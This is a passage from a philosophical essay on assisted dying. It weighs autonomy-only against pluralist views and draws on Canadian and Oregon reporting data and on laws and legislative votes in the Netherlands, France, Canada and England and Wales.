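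A defender of sums could instead argue that the required score should be higher, because there is always a strong reason not to kill anyone. If the score had to be above 9, only the first patient would qualify, as under the joint rule. But a patient who refused to die would still qualify if death would benefit her by 15. She would not qualify if benefits were capped at 10, but anyone who chose the cap for this reason would already believe that nobody may kill a patient who wants to live, so the cap would give no reason for that belief.

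Most people think that a patient who refuses to die has a right that rules out killing her, however much she might gain, so it is a mistake to treat her refusal as just one more consideration to be weighed. A credible pluralism therefore needs limits that no benefit to the patient can outweigh. It may also need conditions that must hold before other considerations can count in favour of an act at all. De Haan treats unbearable suffering as such a condition, and a defender of the joint view can treat the request as one too. Weighing applies to the remaining questions, such as how long a waiting period should be or how much danger to other people would justify it.

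Chang notes that on moderate versions of duty-based ethics, a duty prevails until fulfilling it would do enough harm. A pluralist could similarly let a request prevail over a small loss to the patient, such as the −4 in the table, but not over the loss of forty good years. This pluralist would reject the joint rule's strict welfare condition but still disagree with Davis and Mathison about a healthy young person.

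A limit also needs a definite scope. A limit on killing people who want to live, for example, doesn't protect the man with tuberculosis when he refuses to leave the open ward. Parker mentions a limit that British law already defines, a competent adult's right to refuse treatment. British doctors don't have to weigh thirty years of life against a week of force, because the law requires them to respect the refusal. Pluralists who support such a limit use judgment to set it, so that doctors need less judgment at the bedside.

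### Whether monism avoids judgment

Monism is less simple than the table made it look, which matters because monists may object that having one value is much simpler. The table allowed *r* only three values, but capacity and freedom from pressure come in degrees. One woman who asks to die understands her prognosis perfectly, but her son keeps mentioning the cost of her care. Another woman's family puts no pressure on her, but her memory has begun to fail. A doctor who cares only about autonomy has to decide whether either request is autonomous enough.

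The doctor may not even be able to say which woman's request is more autonomous, because autonomy involves competence, information and freedom from pressure, and no unit measures all three. Suppose neither request seems more autonomous, and then the second woman's memory improves slightly. Her request is now more autonomous than it was, but it still needn't be more autonomous than the first woman's. This is the small-improvement argument again, applied within a single value.

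Hedonists face the same difficulty. Choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of headaches involves only pain, yet it can be as hard as any choice between different values. Blum raises another problem for monists who, like Mill, rank pleasures by quality as well as amount. Even if five units of pleasure from a lifetime's achievement are worth more than five units from ice cream, it is unclear how they compare with a million units from ice cream.

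A monist about autonomy could set a fixed threshold for each part of autonomy, but she would still have to choose the thresholds. Low thresholds would let some patients die on requests that were not truly their own, while high ones would turn away some patients whose requests were truly theirs. The usual reason for thinking the first mistake is worse is that the patient loses so much by dying, but a strict monist couldn't use that reason. She would have to compare the two mistakes only as failures to respect autonomy, and it isn't obvious how she would rank them.

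The autonomy-only view requires fewer judgments than the joint view because it leaves out the question of whether death would benefit the patient. That is an advantage only if the question doesn't matter, and the simplicity of the rule doesn't show that.

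## What patients' reasons and existing laws show

The autonomy-only view leaves out whether death would benefit the patient, but people who ask for help to die usually seem to consider it. Doctors in Canada and Oregon report that patients' reasons for asking mostly concern how their lives were going. Most assisted-dying laws require illness, suffering or both, in addition to a free request. A defender of the autonomy-only view can accept all this and reply that people usually have good reasons for their choices and shouldn't have to prove it. The doctors' reports are still worth examining closely, because people on both sides could easily read too much into them.

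### The reasons doctors report

According to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), 16,499 people received assisted dying in 2024, or 5.1 percent of those who died in the country that year. For about 96 percent of them, natural death was "reasonably foreseeable", which roughly means they were close to death. The other 732 had conditions such as multiple sclerosis or chronic pain and might have lived much longer. The table lists some of the main sources of suffering and the percentage of each group for whom doctors or nurse practitioners reported them.

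| Source of suffering | Close to death (%) | Not close to death (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Losing meaningful activities | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| Losing daily self-care | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Losing independence | 75.4 | 78.7 |
| Losing dignity | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| Poor pain control, or concern about it | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Feeling like a burden | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| Isolation or loneliness | 21.9 | 44.7 |

Canada's report for 2021 recorded loss of meaningful activities for 86.3 percent of recipients and actual or feared inadequate pain control for 57.6 percent. The first figure has since risen, and the second has hardly changed. But new reporting rules took effect in 2023, and Health Canada warns that some later data are not fully comparable with earlier years, so the rise may be due more to the new reporting rules than to a change in patients' reasons.

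Oregon's figures are similar. For 2025, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) reports that patients' most common concerns were loss of autonomy and being less able to do enjoyable things, at 89 percent each, followed by loss of dignity at 65 percent. Ninety-two percent of the patients were in hospice care. Over roughly the first two decades of the law, doctors reported a concern about pain for only about a quarter of patients. Most cases of assisted dying are therefore not mainly an escape from agony, although pain still matters to a large minority of patients in Oregon and to more than half of recipients in Canada. Some of these patients were not in pain but feared that they would be.

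In both places, clinicians fill in the form and can choose several reasons. Canadian practitioners most often selected six. Clinicians don't rank the reasons, so the form doesn't show whether any one of them was decisive. A woman with cancer may have asked to die because she could no longer play the piano, and her doctor may also have ticked pain, dignity and fatigue because they were true as well.

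The figures are limited in what they can show about loneliness and feeling like a burden. Health Canada found that loneliness was never the only source of suffering reported in 2024, and that feeling like a burden was the only one in fewer than five cases. Among people close to death, those who were lonely had 7.5 sources of suffering on average, compared with 5.5 for the others. So hardly anyone seems to have received help to die just because they were lonely. But a man with six sources of suffering, one of them loneliness, might have wanted to go on living if he had been less lonely. To find out, somebody would have to ask him, or give him company and see whether he changed his mind.

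The form also lists only sources of suffering, because Canadian law requires suffering, and practitioners could hardly approve a patient and report none. It has no box for a patient who thinks her decision needs no further reason, though a practitioner could write this under "other", which practitioners selected for about 3 percent of recipients. The figures therefore can't show that patients themselves believe in a welfare condition, or that there should be one.

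### Losing independence

"Loss of autonomy" on a medical form needn't mean what philosophers mean by autonomy, so Oregon's 89 percent doesn't by itself show that dying people value autonomy above almost everything else. For example, a retired carpenter with ALS may be unable to wash, dress or feed himself but still make every decision about his care, guided by what he has always cared about. He has lost his independence, the ability to do things for himself, but he can still govern his life by his own values, and without that ability his request to die would not be autonomous.

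The carpenter's loss can count as suffering, because he hates having strangers wash him, or as a loss of autonomy, because he can no longer be self-reliant, which was one of the values he lived by. For Sumner, who regards autonomy as part of welfare, it can be both. An excellent carer and better equipment might end the carpenter's distress, even though he still couldn't do anything for himself. If he then wanted to live, his distress was probably why he had wanted to die. If he still wanted to die, something else about dependence must have mattered to him, though his doctor would have ticked the same box in either case.

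People can also confuse a patient's reason for wanting to die with a reason for others to respect that wish. "I have lost control of my life" is a reason for wanting to die, while "it's my life" is a reason for letting the patient decide. The carpenter could give the first reason and still think that doctors should refuse people who aren't suffering. A woman in terrible pain who has never cared much about independence could give only the second when asked why she should have help. The official figures include many reasons for wanting to die, but the autonomy-only view is about the reasons for respecting that wish.

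### Requests that did not end in assisted dying

In 2024, 692 Canadians withdrew their requests for an assisted death. The most common reason, given for 315 of them, was that they had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, usually medication. These people wanted to die only while they saw no acceptable relief, so welfare seems to have been what mattered to them. This supports offering relief before granting a request. Davis and Mathison also accept that practice, because an informed patient has to know the alternatives. The withdrawals don't show what to do about patients who know the alternatives and turn them down.

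Another 55 withdrew at least partly because people important to them did not support assisted dying. Relatives can push patients away from an assisted death, as well as towards one, as critics of legalization fear. An assessor who wants to be sure that the decision is the patient's own has reason to ask about both kinds of pressure.

A further 4,017 people died of another cause before they could receive help. Of these, 1,661 had never chosen a date, and half of that group lived for at least 45 days after making their request. Health Canada says delays in the health system may explain some of these deaths, but it also cites studies in which approval relieved patients' distress about losing autonomy, even when they weren't sure they would use it. That fits Colburn's claim that having the option can be good for people who don't take it, but the figure is only weak evidence for it because some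 of the 1,661 may have become too ill to choose.

Davis and Mathison argue that a suffering requirement adds nothing to an autonomy requirement. If they are right, hardly anyone who makes an autonomous request should fail a suffering requirement. Canadian law requires suffering that is intolerable to the patient and that nothing she considers acceptable can relieve, which is very close to Sumner's condition. Canadian assessors found 1,327 people ineligible for assisted dying, and the reasons for those findings are relevant to Davis and Mathison's argument.

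Among ineligible people who were not close to death, 137 failed the suffering requirement. In the same group of ineligible people, assessors recorded a lack of capacity for 48, a lack of informed consent for 58 and a request that wasn't voluntary for 9. These findings cover at most 115 people, so at least 22 of the 137 had no recorded problem with their autonomy.

This suggests that the suffering requirement excludes some people whom an autonomy requirement would admit. But assessors may stop as soon as a person fails one criterion, so they may never have examined the capacity of some of the 22. Canada also requires that the illness or decline cause the suffering, so a man who was simply tired of life could fail however much he suffered. Davis and Mathison would say that the law has no good reason to exclude him.

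Even more people in this group failed the medical requirements. Assessors said that 186 were not in an advanced state of irreversible decline, and that 153 did not have a serious and incurable condition. Among people who were close to death, the most common reason for ineligibility was a lack of capacity. So in Canada, the eligibility of dying patients often depends on their autonomy, while that of other patients depends much more on how ill they are.

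Only 45 of the ineligible people were ruled ineligible because their request wasn't voluntary. This may mean that pressure is rare or that it is hard to see. Practitioners nearly always asked the patient directly, but in about a fifth of the cases where they helped someone close to death, they reported relying on a single source of information. A woman who feels that her family wants her gone may not say so, especially if a relative is in the room. These figures would not capture Velleman's worry, which is about patients whom nobody has pressured.

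### How clinicians weigh the principles

Ebbesen and Pedersen's interviews show that Danish doctors and biologists talk in terms of the four principles, but not how much weight they give each one. If doctors who agree about the principles consistently ranked them in the same order, that might help explain how they decide.

Katie Page tried to measure this in *The four principles* (2012). She used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare the principles two at a time and say which matters more and by how much. A calculation then turns their answers into a weight for each principle. Page also gave participants four written scenarios in which the principles conflicted, and asked them how ethical a course of action was and whether they would take it themselves.

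On average, the participants gave the most weight to avoiding harm, but these weights did not seem to predict their judgments about the scenarios. For example, knowing that someone put autonomy first was little help in guessing what they would say about a patient whose choice was bad for him.

One explanation is that people don't know their own priorities very well. Another is that they have no fixed priorities because the importance of a principle depends on the case, as Ross would have expected. For example, a doctor may sincerely put autonomy first and still keep the man with tuberculosis off the open ward, since the danger to other patients is great and the restriction is fairly small. Page's study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its four scenarios may have been too few to detect a weak connection.

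Clinicians can also act differently from what they or their rules say, as Holzman's example of Dutch doctors relying on physical signs suggests. A study of how doctors weigh values should therefore look at which requests they grant as well as how they answer questionnaires. But even perfect information would only show what doctors think is important. If most of them put avoiding harm first, a patient could still ask whether they are right, and whether helping her die would harm her more than refusing.

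### What laws require besides a free request

All the laws compared here require a competent and voluntary request. They differ in what else they require.

| Place | Illness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Terminal, with death expected within six months | No requirement |
| Netherlands | Need not be terminal | Unbearable, with no prospect of improvement |
| Canada | Serious and incurable, with advanced and irreversible decline | Intolerable to the patient, with no relief she accepts |
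| France | Serious and incurable | Linked to the illness |
| England and Wales (rejected bill) | Terminal, with death expected within six months | No requirement |
| Germany (2020 judgment) | No requirement allowed | No requirement allowed |

In Oregon, the concerns that doctors report do not affect who qualifies, because the only medical test is the prognosis. The law therefore fits neither the joint view nor the autonomy-only view very well, though someone who holds either could support it as a cautious first step.

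The Dutch law, in force since 2002, is closer to the joint view. The doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement. Doctor and patient must also agree that there is no reasonable alternative, and the doctor must consult at least one independent colleague. In December 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had helped Edward Brongersma to die. Brongersma was an 86-year-old former senator who was tired of life. The court held that suffering must come mainly from a recognized medical condition, which is also Sumner's view. Mental illness can be such a condition, even without physical disease.

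Canadian law lets the patient judge whether her suffering is intolerable, but not whether she is ill enough to qualify. A woman in the early stages of a degenerative disease may find her life intolerable and still not qualify, because her decline isn't advanced. This rule makes more sense if lawmakers wanted evidence that other people could check, as well as the patient's own judgment. It would be an odd rule if only the patient could say when death would be a benefit.

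France's parliament adopted its assisted dying law in July 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld it with reservations, which means officials must interpret parts of it as the Council laid down, and the president signed it in August. The law requires both a serious illness and suffering. The version that the National Assembly passed in May 2025 required a serious and incurable illness that threatened the patient's life and was in an advanced or terminal phase. It also required constant suffering that either resisted treatment or, if the patient had declined or stopped treatment, was unbearable in her own view. Psychological suffering alone was not enough. Under these conditions, a patient could refuse treatment and still qualify for help to die, but only if she was gravely ill.

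A law can have several conditions even if its supporters recognize only one value. So most of these laws may not reflect pluralism, even though they require both a free choice and signs that the patient is badly off. Imagine three lawmakers who vote for a rule that requires unbearable suffering. The first believes it is wrong to help someone die unless death would benefit that person. The second believes a free request is enough, but knows the bill will fail without the suffering condition. The third agrees that a free request is enough, but worries that assessors will sometimes miss depression or pressure, and expects fewer such mistakes among people who have an obvious reason to want to die.

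All three lawmakers vote for the same text. One could tell the first from the third by asking whether they would keep the condition if assessors never made mistakes about autonomy, since the first would keep it and the third would drop it. Legislatures rarely have to answer that question, so the text of a law is poor evidence of what the lawmakers think matters in itself.

### Mental illness in Canada

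Canada's treatment of mental illness shows how many considerations can lie behind a single rule. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that parliament opened assisted dying to people who were not close to death after a 2019 Quebec court ruling, but excluded those whose only condition was a mental illness. While debating the change, parliament added a clause that would end the exclusion in March 2023. It later postponed that date to 2024 and then to March 2027. Bill C-41, which the government introduced in October 2026, would remove the date, so the exclusion would continue indefinitely. The bill would also prevent a person with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the medical requirement.

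The Department of Justice Canada lists the autonomy of eligible people and the protection of vulnerable people among the interests the bill tries to balance. The Canadian Psychiatric Association (2026) takes no position on whether mental illness alone should qualify. It describes health care decisions as balancing the clinician's duty to offer treatment and hope against the person's right to make informed decisions about their own suffering. It also warns against reinforcing potentially discriminatory assumptions about people with mental disorders, including about their capacity to decide.

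That warning matters because a general doubt about capacity can't easily justify the exclusion. In Canada, a woman with severe depression and terminal cancer may already ask for help to die because of her cancer, and assessors then decide whether she has capacity. If they can judge her capacity, they can presumably judge that of a woman who has only depression. A better reason for the exclusion is that doctors find it very hard to predict whether a mental illness will improve. But this is mainly a worry about what the patient would lose by dying, so it supports the exclusion only if her welfare matters as well as her choice. Someone who holds the autonomy-only view could still want her to know how uncertain her prognosis is and to wait long enough to show that her wish is settled, but would have no reason to refuse her permanently.

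In November 2026, MPs voted by 225 to 89 to send the bill to a committee for study. It is hard to tell from the vote which value they put first, because the bill would narrow access through the exclusion but also widen it by letting people request assisted dying in advance, in provinces that have passed laws to make this safe. MPs might have voted for it because they cared mostly about autonomy and wanted advance requests, or because they cared mostly about protection and wanted the exclusion. According to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), nearly 40 Conservatives voted yes although some had raised concerns, and a Liberal who had chaired a committee on the subject agreed with Conservatives who wanted to split the bill in two.

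### The vote in England and Wales

On September 11, 2026, the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill that would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for help to die, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, reports that an almost identical bill had passed the Commons by 23 votes the year before, but opponents in the House of Lords prolonged debate until time ran out. The government took no side, and MPs voted according to their consciences.

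Supporters appealed to more than choice. In the debate on the earlier bill, the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse appealed to dying people's suffering, saying that they were "begging us for mercy" (Hansard, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*, 2025). He also said that the bill was about how to face death, not about choosing it. This makes the decision sound smaller than a decision to die, since a person with a few months left gives up much less than a healthy person would. That argument suits a defence of a six-month limit, but it would not help defend the autonomy-only view.

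The bill's opponents appealed to several values too. Some feared relatives would coerce vulnerable people, and some thought the safeguards for disabled people were too weak. The Royal College of Psychiatrists said too many questions about protecting people with mental illness remained unanswered. The Catholic archbishop Richard Moth called the bill "wrong in principle". Only Moth's objection would count against a law with perfect safeguards. An MP who believed that a free request is always enough could still have voted against the bill if she doubted that two doctors and a panel would notice when a request wasn't free.

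Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, said that when he has to judge whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right." If Ahmed's experience is typical, a prognosis is a less objective test than defenders of terminal-illness rules suppose, and some people who qualified would have had much longer to live than they thought. If only a patient's free and informed choice matters, the remedy is to tell her how unreliable the estimate is and let her decide. But if death must also benefit her, a mistaken prognosis could mean that the law allowed a death it should have prevented.
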